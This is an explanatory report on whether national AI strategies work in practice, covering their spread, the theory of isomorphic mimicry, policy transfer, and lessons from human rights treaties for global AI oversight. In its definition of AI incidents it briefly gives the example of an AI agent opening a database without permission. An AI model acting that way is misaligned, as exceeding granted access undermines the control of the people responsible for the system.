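# Whether national AI strategies work in practice, and what that means for global oversight of AI

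## What national AI strategies are and how they spread

A national AI strategy is a government document that deals solely with artificial intelligence and covers the whole country. In 2017, Canada published what is widely regarded as the first, and by the end of 2025 another 94 countries had published their own. That count comes from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which is based on a search for such documents in 205 UN member and non-member states.

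Their definition excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector or part of government, such as Canada's AI plan for its federal civil service. A document can count as a national strategy whatever its title, and the main British one is called an "action plan". *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy repository, describes it as the UK government's central AI strategy document.

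### What a strategy contains

Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of a strategy into goals, approaches and principles. Goals are what the government wants to achieve, approaches are how it will pursue them, and principles are the values it promises to respect.

Canada's newest strategy, *AI for All*, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026, has goals, approaches and principles. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), the goals include adding nearly 200 billion Canadian dollars to the economy, creating 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years, and raising AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The approaches include a public supercomputer, entry-level AI training for all Canadians and help for small and medium-sized businesses. The federal government also commits to being an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms, buying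 from them to give them a dependable source of demand. As for principles, the government describes trust as the strategy's "north star", according to the legal directory Legal 500.

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), launched on 27 March 2025, aims to make the country Africa's leading hub for AI model innovation. The strategy has three pillars, which the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy* lists as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Eight principles guide the work, and the government also commits to ethical oversight and national control over data. It will be much harder to determine whether Kenya has become a leading hub than to check in 2034 whether 60 percent of Canadian businesses use AI.

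Most strategies cover similar topics. In *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), Roxana Radu of the University of Oxford compared 25 of them on government use of AI, ethics, regulation, the environment, international cooperation, public funding, support for business, and the retraining of workers. These eight headings give a fair idea of what a strategy usually contains.

### Strategies, laws, regulators and safety institutes

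A strategy sets out intentions, while a law creates enforceable duties. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes an example of each. On 23 July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, a broad strategy on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Ten days later, duties under the European Union's AI Act began to apply to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including duties to assess risks and disclose information. A company can disregard the American plan without breaking the law, but not the European duties. Governments sometimes issue strategies and binding rules together. The White House published three executive orders alongside its plan, and those orders bind federal agencies.

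A regulator is a public body that applies the law to particular companies. Depending on its powers, it can demand records, investigate complaints and impose fines. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Official names vary, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute. Several of these institutes cooperate through an international network. Testing is separate from regulating, so an institute may find a dangerous fault in a model but have no power to order a repair. The United Kingdom combines light regulation with a state-backed institute, according to *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) from the Dutch think tank Clingendael.

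A country can therefore have a strategy but little of what the strategy describes. Kenya's strategy included building a robust governance framework as an objective. Four months after its launch, the University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) still named the lack of responsive regulatory frameworks as a problem. Canada is in a similar position on some points. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the strategy includes modernising privacy and online safety laws and strengthening the country's AI safety capabilities. Parliament would still have to pass the laws, and the safety work would still need funding and staff.

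### How many countries have one

China and Finland published strategies in the same year as Canada. Faveri and Bhasin report that 49 countries had one by the end of 2020. The total reached 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, a little under half of the states they searched. Another 30 governments were drafting a strategy, and five had called for one. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries also had regional strategies.

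National AI strategies seem to have spread at a fairly steady pace, although Faveri and Bhasin describe it as quickening, especially after 2020. By their own totals, about twelve new countries a year published a strategy up to the end of 2020, and nine or ten a year have done so since. The comparison is rough because the earlier totals may rest on a slightly different definition. The change in who publishes is clearer. The early strategies came from a small group of technologically advanced states, but Stanford HAI found that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the new ones by 2024.

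The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the World Development Report for the year, gives a lower count of "more than 80" countries with national AI strategies as of June 2026. Most of the gap is probably because the World Bank team mapped only strategies whose full text it could find online, while Faveri and Bhasin included ten countries, among them Algeria, Ghana and Latvia, whose strategies exist but are not accessible. Without those ten, their total falls to 85.

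South Africa accounts for one more. Faveri and Bhasin include it, but the World Bank left it off its map because the country withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

Some disagreements come from judgment calls about single countries:

- **Tunisia** adopted a strategy in 2022 according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, while Faveri and Bhasin list it as still in progress.
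- **Mexico** has a strategy in Faveri and Bhasin's list and is still developing one in Stanford HAI's account.
- **Lebanon and Switzerland** appear on the World Bank map on the strength of strategies for particular sectors, which its general definition would leave out.

Even within Faveri and Bhasin's paper, the counts differ slightly. The text gives 95 countries with a strategy and 30 with one in progress, while the appendix lists 93 and 32, so two countries seem to have changed category. The figure of 95 is best read as accurate to within a few countries. Much larger numbers usually measure something else. The OECD repository holds more than a thousand entries, but these are policy initiatives of every kind, including a municipal ordinance on responsible AI use in Escobar, Argentina.

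The World Bank's count has the latest cut-off date, and Faveri and Bhasin's is the more inclusive, but both will date quickly. For example, Faveri and Bhasin placed Gabon among the five countries where the government had only called for a strategy. At the end of November 2026, Gabon was close to having one. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that officials and development partners had reviewed a draft.

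The World Bank found a dedicated AI strategy in only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, but in more than half of high-income countries. Much of the recent growth in national strategies must therefore have come from middle-income countries.

### Form and function

All these totals count published strategies. Stanford HAI warns that its own map of strategies should be taken as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

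A town could set up a fire brigade with uniforms, a red engine and a sign over the station door, but no water in the engine and no hydrant at the station. Anyone counting the region's fire brigades would include it because it has the form of one, meaning the features by which people recognise a fire brigade. But it could not perform a fire brigade's function, which is to put out fires.

State capability is a government's ability to do in practice what its laws and plans say. Governments can also adopt the form of institutions that work elsewhere without their function, which development scholars call isomorphic mimicry. In AI governance, the form includes a published strategy, a list of ethical principles and an agency with AI in its name. The function is harder to see from outside. It depends on whether officials can find out what an AI system does and make someone fix it when it does harm.

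Gaps between written policy and practice also occur outside AI. The World Bank found that countries at every income level struggle to enforce data protection rules, even where the rules look robust on paper.

An observer can easily misjudge a country by its AI strategy. A strategy published last year with no results yet may be unfinished rather than deceptive, since the government may have planned to carry it out later. A government may also have capable inspectors but no strategy, and a count of strategies would miss them.

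### Frontier models, inspection and incidents

The importance of a missing function depends on what there is to oversee and where it is. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a letter and summarising a contract. As the technology improves, a model can stop being a frontier model without getting worse.

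A host state is a state in whose jurisdiction companies develop or train frontier models. There are few of them. The World Bank concludes that few economies can build the most advanced hardware, data centres and models, and at the end of 2025 most of the leading publicly listed AI companies were based in the United States or China. A country that trains its own model is not necessarily a host state. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), Apertus performs below the frontier, although the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with a model from Meta.

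Countries without a frontier developer still have reasons to test AI systems themselves. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI about what countries need to benefit from the technology. Countries can benefit without building frontier models, but systems often perform much worse in languages that are poorly represented in their data, and in some of those languages users can get around the safety protections more easily. A test in English at the developer's headquarters could miss both problems. The panel points to test sets developed with native speakers as one way for countries to check for these problems themselves.

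Inspection means examining a model, its developer or its records without relying on the developer's word, so a government that only reads or files a company's safety report has not carried out an inspection. An inspector might run independent tests on a model before its release, or check internal logs to see whether the company followed its own safety procedures.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what was authorised. Examples include hospital software wrongly sending a seriously ill patient home, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) opening a database without permission, even if it damages nothing. Governments often learn of such events only if someone reports them. California, where several of the largest developers are based, passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols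 and report incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Most of the 95 governments with a strategy have no such developers on their territory, so it is less obvious what they could require and of whom.

Pressure for international action is growing all the same. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the head of the United Nations called on countries in late November 2026 to put AI safety safeguards in place within a year. Governments' ability to do so depends on more than their published plans, which raises two questions. Do national AI strategies work in practice, or do they exist only on paper? And if many exist only on paper, does that weaken global oversight of AI, given that only a few states host the companies that build the most capable models?

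## The case that many strategies are mimicry

The idea that an institution can exist largely for show is much older than AI policy. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why schools, hospitals and government offices have elaborate official structures that much of their daily work doesn't follow. They argued that organisations adopt departments, rules and job titles partly to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation, and partly because everyone expects a proper organisation to have them. For example, a company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

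An organisation that meets such expectations gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as sound and keep funding it. But the expected structure often fits the work badly, and strict enforcement of the official rules would expose the misfit. Many organisations therefore allow a lasting gap between what they formally adopt and what they do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff solve problems informally, goals become vague, and managers avoid collecting data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Funders and accrediting agencies go along with this because taking credentials at face value gives them a steadier relationship with the organisation than inspection would.

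Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders find results hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a graduate badly. The results of AI oversight are hard to judge too, since much of its success would consist of preventing harm.

### Three pressures to look alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field become similar through coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

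Coercive pressure comes from law, politics or dependence on someone more powerful. The EU's AI Act obliged all 27 member states to reach governance milestones by August 2025. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that only eight had formally designated their national enforcement bodies. Countries outside the EU face softer pressure. The World Bank notes that some adopt similar laws for political reasons or to keep access to the European market.

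Mimetic pressure arises when a government is unsure how to handle a new problem and looks to others that seem to know. Kazakhstan's 2025 AI law sorts AI systems into the same risk tiers as the European act and adds its own classification for highly autonomous systems. When Kazakhstan passed the law, most of the European duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect, so whatever its reasons were, it could not have been copying a proven success. The EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 or later.

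Normative pressure comes from professions, because experts who share a training and a literature tend to recommend the same things wherever they work. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with the German development agency GIZ and with UNESCO, and drew on their expertise in AI ethics and digital governance. A single strategy can easily reflect all three pressures without anyone acting in bad faith.

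### How mimicry becomes the safe choice

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, applied these ideas to whole governments. They wanted to know how poor countries and donors could spend decades on reform and gain so little state capability. Part of their answer was isomorphic mimicry, the copying of form without function. They used three cases to show what it looks like:

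- **India:** Researchers who surveyed rural schools in several states in 1996 found 48 percent of teachers absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that paid for buildings, new teachers and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent.
- **Mozambique:** The government passed new budget laws and installed a modern system for managing public money. On a standard donor assessment, the country averaged a B for what had changed on paper and a C for what had changed in practice. Officials in the ministries said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.
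- **Solomon Islands:** A foreign aid mission built a courthouse and a jail that each cost millions of dollars. The court used its new building twice in the first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Pritchett and colleagues attribute these failures to incentives. An organisation can win legitimacy by producing results, or by pointing out that its design works in another country and that experts recommend it. Producing results is the better route only if the people who control money and promotion can recognise and reward real improvement. Otherwise, copying such a design is safer for almost everyone involved.

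A minister can defend an internationally recommended design even if it fails, but will take the blame if a home-made one does. Officials below the minister have little reason to adapt a service to local needs if their superiors reward only compliance. Donors have to account for their spending each year, and training sessions and adopted reforms are easy to count. *The Development Process*, a research brief from the UN university institute UNU-WIDER, adds that aid conditions can encourage imitation and discourage experiments. Each person behaves sensibly but the service does not improve, a situation Pritchett and colleagues call a capability trap.

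### Premature load bearing

A country that copies an organisation usually copies its workload too. A new agency modelled on a Danish one has, on paper, the same duties from its first day, but it may have a tenth of the staff and none of the experience. Premature load bearing means giving a new institution tasks so far beyond its abilities that it fails and loses support. The agency also loses the chance to learn on easier tasks, and politicians who backed the reform become less willing to back the next one.

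The usual remedies can prolong the problem. Reformers may replace the policy with a better one that is just as hard to carry out. They may train the staff, which helps little if the organisation has far more work than even trained staff could do. Donors may set up a parallel unit for their own project, which often succeeds but costs more than the government could ever afford nationwide. Or everyone may agree to spend more on the existing design because it is known to work in countries such as Denmark. It is often better to reduce the tasks to what the agency can manage, but Pritchett and colleagues observe that professionals find this unattractive because it looks unambitious.

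### How long weak states would need

To show how slowly state capability grows, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would need to reach the level of Singapore. They took three ratings for 2008: the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, a measure of how efficiently a government uses its resources from the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, and the Failed State Index's measure of deterioration in public services. They rescaled each so that Somalia was at the bottom and Singapore at the top. Then they assumed that every country had started from the bottom at independence and had improved by the same amount each year since. This gives:

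years needed = (Singapore's score − country's score) ÷ average gain per year

average gain per year = (country's score − Somalia's score) ÷ years since independence

On a scale from 1 to 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 for government effectiveness. It had been independent for 60 years and had gained 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. With 7.5 points still to go, it would need 300 years. The results for all three ratings, in years, include:

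| | Government effectiveness | Resource efficiency | Public services | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 15 countries | 325 | 488 | 1,204 | 672 |
| Countries ranked 15th to 30th from the bottom | 140 | 181 | 305 | 209 |
| Haiti | 640 | 583 | 4,080 | 1,768 |
| Afghanistan | 834 | 1,501 | 1,931 | 1,422 |
| Myanmar | 302 | 750 | 500 | 517 |
| Nigeria | 111 | 82 | 400 | 198 |
| Pakistan | 112 | 104 | 153 | 123 |

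Assuming that countries had no capability at independence overstates the pace of progress in any that already had some. The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful, because a country that stagnated for fifty years and then improved quickly for ten would still get the slow average.

The results are also very sensitive near the bottom of the scale. If Myanmar had scored 1.5 instead of 2.5, its wait would have been 1,020 years. Haiti's figure is so large in large part because the formula spreads its small gains over the two centuries since its independence in 1804. With the same scores and independence in 1948, Haiti would need about 520 years.

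A second calculation, which avoids the question of independence, uses ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption from the International Country Risk Guide, starting in 1985. The median country had not improved on either. Most of the 30 or so lowest-rated countries had declined, so at their own pace they would never reach Singapore's level. At the average pace of all countries, they would need between 314 and 503 years to match its bureaucracy.

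The individual numbers are too rough to take literally, but both calculations suggest that a government with a five-year AI strategy cannot count on the rest of the state becoming much more capable in those five years.

### Why AI strategies are a likely case

Countries can benefit from mimicry in AI governance because an outsider can find and read a strategy in an afternoon, but would need months to establish whether a regulator works. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, complain that the best-known trackers of AI policy list a country's documents and their status, but often leave out which duties the documents impose, on whom and with what legal force. If an index of AI readiness relied on such lists, a country's score would rise as soon as it published a new document. A donor can also report the document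 as a completed project, and a minister can announce it at a summit. Some indices look beyond documents. The AGILE Index 2025 compared how well 40 countries can put AI regulation into practice, and Chowdhury and Das report that middle-income countries trailed high-income ones by over 40 percentage points.

To measure what trackers miss, Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions are converging on similar kinds of rules but differ in how much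 force they give them.

This fits the theory and extends the pattern to rich countries. It does not prove mimicry, because a government may prefer voluntary rules for its own reasons. Japan, for example, deliberately left penalties out of its 2025 AI law and relies on publicity and existing laws to get companies to comply.

Bangladesh may be heading for premature load bearing. The national AI policy it published in early 2026 would create seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. The policy also calls for a national language model and would require impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. Income per person is about US$2,800, and major government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the seven bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials borrowed from another part of government,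 most with no background in machine learning. They add that a framework nobody can enforce does harm of its own, because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe a regulator is at work.

The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" to warn against adopting other countries' best practices in AI governance without the capacity to enforce them. It cites *Building State Capability* (2017), a later book by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock. The World Bank recommends spending money on enforcing the tools that prove effective. It advises countries with weak regulators to start with their existing laws, work out where those fall short, and use voluntary international standards to build up good practice.

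The warning is notable because the World Bank is one of the large development agencies whose incentives are criticised in the theory. Woolcock worked there when he co-wrote *Looking Like a State*. But the World Bank is warning about a risk, and it does not estimate how many strategies are mimicry.

### Three predictions

If many national AI strategies are mimicry, their spread should leave traces that researchers can look for.

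**If many strategies are mimicry, documents should spread faster than budgets and staff.** The number of countries with a strategy nearly doubled in the five years to the end of 2025. We would expect the number with funded and staffed offices to carry one out to have grown much more slowly, and many countries to still lack such offices several years after publishing a strategy. Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023, but the Responsible AI Office it promised still did not exist in April 2026. The prediction would be wrong if governments usually provided the money and staff, including regulators' budgets, within a few years of publication.

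**If strategies are mimicry, their content should follow foreign models more closely than domestic needs.** In public finance, most of 31 African governments in one survey were pursuing the same kinds of advanced budget reform, often several at once, although rich countries differ widely in how they budget. Philipp Krause (2013), in the Overseas Development Institute paper *Of Institutions and Butterflies*, thought it inconceivable that a sound analysis of each country's needs could have produced such uniformity. In AI, Faveri and Bhasin found support for national research in 71 of the 74 strategies they coded, and a commitment to ethical AI use in 68. They suggest that these have become baseline expectations for any credible strategy, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

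Similarity alone is weak evidence of mimicry, since some needs are the same everywhere. Stronger evidence would be strategies that leave out important local problems, or content that can be traced to outsiders who supplied it. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy is one example. Google committed US$2.1 million to its development, and Chowdhury and Das say that a Google report guided the strategy towards putting services in the cloud, which Google sells. Nigeria's 2019 data protection rules are a weaker example. They closely follow the EU's, and analysts cited by iAfrica say they neglect children's rights and automated decisions, but the EU regulation covers both subjects, so copying it would not explain the gaps.

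Copying may also matter less than who takes part in making a strategy. According to Techpoint Africa, Kiito Shilongo, a policy fellow at Mozilla, warns that the greater danger is AI policy made without the people it should protect. An original strategy could also leave those people out.

**If many strategies are mimicry, we would expect governments and donors to measure success by adoption.** Their reports would count policies approved, officials trained and conferences held, and would rarely count AI systems examined or faults corrected. Of the three predictions, this one is the least useful for telling mimicry from honest effort, because even the most serious programme has little else to report in its first year or two.

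### Mimicry or youth

The main objection to the theory is that its label fits any young institution. Every effective regulator once had an office, a legal mandate and almost no results. Ghana's cabinet approved the national strategy only in February 2026, two months before Chowdhury and Das pointed to the missing office. Their figures for Rwanda raise the same difficulty. In 2023, the year the government approved its AI policy, it had found US$1.2 million of the estimated US$76.5 million that the policy would cost over five years, or less than 2 percent. Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had still not opened by April 2026, which is more worrying. But the share of Rwandans using the internet rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024, so the government was making progress on something its AI plans depend on.

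Krause's objection goes further, because he thinks good institutions often begin as copies. In the late nineteenth century, Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, then adapted them successfully. He also defends governments that copy insincerely. If donors offer cheap loans in return for a certain document, writing it is a rational way to raise money, and the problem lies mainly with the donors. He criticises only what he calls institutional ventriloquism, in which a state is too fragmented to act with one purpose and foreign-funded consultants plan and carry out its reforms. On this view, one can learn little about a government from a borrowed text without knowing whether its own officials can change it. Researchers who study policy transfer, the use in one place of policies developed in another, start from a similarly favourable view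 of borrowing.

Pritchett and colleagues' version of the theory is also hard to refute. They say that new policies, training, protected projects and extra money can all prolong failure, so a determined critic could dismiss nearly any sign of progress. Meyer and Rowan were more cautious. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are ineffective overall, and thought that public commitments might lead staff to work harder behind the scenes to make things work.

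The gap between paper and practice should narrow as a young institution gains staff and experience, but it should last if the strategy is mimicry. Time is therefore the best way to tell the two apart, and strategies from 2017 to 2020 are a fairer test than those from 2024 or 2025. Indonesia published its strategy in 2020, and Chowdhury and Das report that the AI Ethics Council it called for still did not exist in April 2026. The youth of Indonesia's institutions is a poor explanation for a delay of more than five years.

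A proper test would measure the same function twice, as the Indian researchers did when they counted absent teachers in 1996 and again in 2008. For AI, researchers could count the systems a regulator has examined, or the complaints that led a company or ministry to change something. Anti-money-laundering assessors already score a country's rules and its results separately.

Some evidence is available before a strategy has results to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats a government's ability to carry out its commitments as depending on mandates and budgets. A government that means to act can give a new body legal powers and permanent staff early on. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations built on appearances would try to minimise inspection, so publishing missed targets would be evidence against mimicry.

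Chowdhury and Das recommend that developing countries begin with one well-funded regulator that has real authority, and with only two or three sectors of the economy. If Bangladesh replaced its seven planned bodies with one properly staffed regulator, its policy would look less impressive in an international comparison but would be much harder to call mimicry.

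## The case that borrowed strategies are useful

Governments often borrow policies from each other. Reading about how another country tackled the same problem can save officials time and help them avoid some mistakes. Political scientists call this policy transfer. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000), which builds on their 1996 article, describes it as a process in which people use knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop their own in another.

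On this view, whether borrowing is good or bad depends largely on how much a government borrows and how well it understands what it borrows.

### Degrees of borrowing

Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer:

- **Copying** means taking over a whole policy. Nigeria's 2019 data protection rules, which closely follow the EU's, come near to this.
- **Emulation** means taking the ideas behind a policy but working out the details at home. Kazakhstan's AI law, with its European risk tiers and one added category, is an example.
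- **Combination** means mixing policies from several places. *African National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2025), a review of 45 articles, describes a proposal for African governments to select and adapt the best practices of India, China, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Inspiration** means that a foreign policy prompts a change at home, but the result owes little to the original design. Public AI registers, which are lists of the AI systems that governments use, may have spread this way. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 17 national and transnational registers. Those that appeared at around the same time were no more alike than the rest, and there was no clear grouping by region.

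### How borrowing goes wrong

Dolowitz and Marsh also give three reasons why transfers fail. A transfer is uninformed if the borrowers know too little about how the policy works in its home country. It is incomplete if they leave out something that made the policy succeed there, and inappropriate if they overlook important economic, social or political differences between the two countries.

Kazakhstan's law may be uninformed through no fault of its drafters, because when they wrote it nobody knew how most of the European duties for high-risk systems would work in practice.

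AI registers may include examples of incomplete transfer. Das and Guha examined 8,368 entries and found that registers with fields for many kinds of information often had many blanks. A government can easily copy a form, but someone still has to find out which systems each agency uses and enter the details. The blanks show that a detailed form doesn't guarantee complete entries, but they don't prove that these governments borrowed their forms.

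The clearest candidates for inappropriate transfer are plans to build a bit of everything. Kerry and Mishra (2026) say in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* that many governments are trying to replicate a general "AI stack" of chips, computing power, large models and generic regulation, whatever their economies are good at. They suggest that Bangladesh start with its clothing industry, where AI could check garment quality. The country's 2026 policy calls for a national language model instead. That might still be worthwhile if foreign models serve Bengali speakers badly, so a plan that resembles other countries' plans can sometimes meet a local need.

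All three failures can produce a policy that looks like the original but doesn't work like it, even though nobody was pretending. Whether a government was pretending matters because the remedies differ. Better information about the original policy should help a government that misunderstood it, but would do little for one that only wanted the document.

### Why similar texts can have different causes

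Researchers who study policy diffusion ask how one government's choices affect another's. *Transnational diffusion*, a handbook chapter by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, groups the explanations into learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Emulation here means borrowing a policy because it has become the accepted thing to have, whereas Dolowitz and Marsh use the word for a degree of borrowing.

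Nearly every AI strategy contains a promise to support national research. Officials could have arrived at it in any of these ways:

- **Learning:** They studied countries that had funded AI research early and concluded that the money was well spent.
- **Competition:** They feared losing researchers and companies to a neighbour that already offered grants.
- **Coercion:** A lender or a more powerful partner made the promise a condition of its support.
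- **Emulation:** Every respectable strategy already had such a promise, and leaving it out would have looked odd.

Policymakers might also have thought of the idea themselves. Faveri and Bhasin warn that without a timeline, analysts can mistake a coincidence for the effect of communication or coercion. The resulting sentence in the strategy could be the same in each case. Aydin points out in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that it is often hard to tell whether policymakers had a foreign model imposed on them, imitated it automatically, or learned from it.

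Faveri and Bhasin think Kenya's aim of becoming Africa's leading AI hub directly reflects the African Union's priorities for the continent. But rivalry with other African countries would explain the aim just as well, since only one country can be the leading hub.

Das and Guha say that to identify the cause, researchers need evidence of a relationship between the governments, such as a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network or a record of how officials made their decisions. Google's funding of Nigeria's strategy is evidence of outside influence, but it doesn't show whether Nigerian officials weighed Google's advice and agreed with it. Similar wording therefore cannot resolve the disagreement over whether governments are mimicking or learning, and what they do afterwards is better evidence.

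### Something for reformers to demand

A published strategy can help people who want the government to act on AI. Without a lead ministry, every ministry can treat AI as someone else's job. If the strategy puts one in charge, members of parliament know which minister to question, and that ministry's officials can cite the strategy when they ask for money.

Ghana's experience both supports this argument and shows its limits. The government had publicly promised a Responsible AI Office, so Chowdhury and Das could criticise it for the delay, but the promise had not been enough to get the office opened.

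Someone also has to demand that governments keep their word. Fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded encourage public consultation, so many governments may have done little to involve the groups most likely to make that demand.

### What human rights treaties show about public promises

Defenders of borrowed strategies can also argue that a promise made for show may become binding later. Human rights treaties are a useful comparison because many governments ratified them without intending to comply, and researchers have decades of data on what those governments did afterward.

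Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of the six main UN human rights treaties each country had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. They used annual reports, mainly from the US State Department, to rate each government's record of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale. They then estimated how ratification and NGO membership were related to that rating, after allowing for income, trade, democracy, population and past repression.

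From these estimates, they calculated the chance that an otherwise average country would be at the middle point of the scale, which they call widespread repression:

| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy without NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy without NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy with strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |

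Countries that ratified more human rights treaties tended to have worse human rights records, while countries with more NGO links had better ones. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify to gain legitimacy, knowing that the treaties contain no real penalties. But mass ratification also makes human rights a standard that hardly anyone can openly reject, and campaigners use it to embarrass governments into improving.

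Much in these results supports the sceptics. Ratification itself was not linked to any improvement. The benefit came with NGO links, which Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected to help whether or not a government had ratified. If the same is true of AI, campaigners may gain from a worldwide expectation that governments should oversee AI, but a country's own strategy may add little.

The evidence that ratification makes things worse is weaker. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui adjusted for differences between years, the negative link shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant, while the NGO link persisted. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) gives a reason to doubt the negative link altogether, which is that monitoring organisations have become stricter over time, so a government that behaved the same way as before could get a worse report. After correcting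 for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified showed more respect for human rights.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a reporting problem by comparing State Department reports on a random sample of 15 countries from before and after the countries ratified the torture convention. They found no consistent growth in length or detail, but their check could easily miss a slow change in standards that affected every country. Fariss's correction doesn't prove that treaties work, though. According to The Journalist's Resource, Fariss concluded in an earlier study that governments with better records may be more likely to ratify the torture convention, that the treaty may have some effect, or both.

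In a second study, *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) used data up to 2003 to test whether the promises needed more time to take effect. They studied countries that were already repressive when they ratified the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights, and found no systematic effect at any interval from one to fifteen years. The most violent governments improved about half the time, whether or not they had ratified. This study also relied on reports whose standards may have changed, although it adjusted for differences between years.

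The comparison with AI is imperfect. UN committees monitor the treaties, whereas a national AI strategy often has no outside monitor. But a ruler who depends on torture has a strong reason to break a promise to stop, while most governments would like the jobs and research centres that their strategies describe. They have less reason to want a regulator that can fine companies they hope to attract or stop a ministry from using a faulty system. If public promises do come to bind governments, we expect promises about investment to do so before promises about oversight.

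### Signals to investors and partners

Publishing a strategy may also help a country attract outside funding. An investor choosing between two countries might prefer the one whose government has said it wants AI companies and explained what support they can expect. Development agencies might respond even more readily, because a strategy gives them a list of projects to fund.

But a signal carries information only if an insincere government would find it hard to send, and treaty ratification stopped being hard. In their later study, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that repressive governments were as likely to ratify as governments that respected human rights, and that by 2003 nearly all governments in both groups had ratified. AI strategies are heading the same way. Having one made a country stand out in 2017, but it is a much weaker signal now that so many countries have one. Rwanda's strategy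 still carries some information because almost no other low-income country has one.

Governments can make the signal more credible by spending money. Canada's commitment to buy from Canadian AI firms would be expensive to keep, so companies have more reason to take it seriously than they would a general statement of support.

In Kerry and Mishra's analysis of private AI investment from 2014 to 2025, countries tended to attract AI businesses where they already had related industries, demand, or institutions able to use the technology. This suggests that investors look for things a strategy document cannot supply. However, Kerry and Mishra did not compare countries with and without strategies, so their data do not rule out a small effect.

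### Why a late adopter might copy

The simplest argument for borrowing is that it saves time and expertise. A government with few AI specialists can learn from other countries' strategies in a few weeks and keep those specialists for carrying out its own strategy. *African National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* recommends imitation to late adopters for this reason, and notes that China and other countries caught up in AI by learning from the United States.

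The review also includes a good example of adapting a borrowed idea to local means. Kenya wanted to teach computing at postgraduate level but lacked lecturers and equipment, so it began with a one-year diploma in AI at the University of Nairobi. The diploma was cheaper and quicker than a master's degree and open to graduates of other subjects. Some of those who completed it went abroad for master's degrees and doctorates, then returned and helped start full degree programmes.

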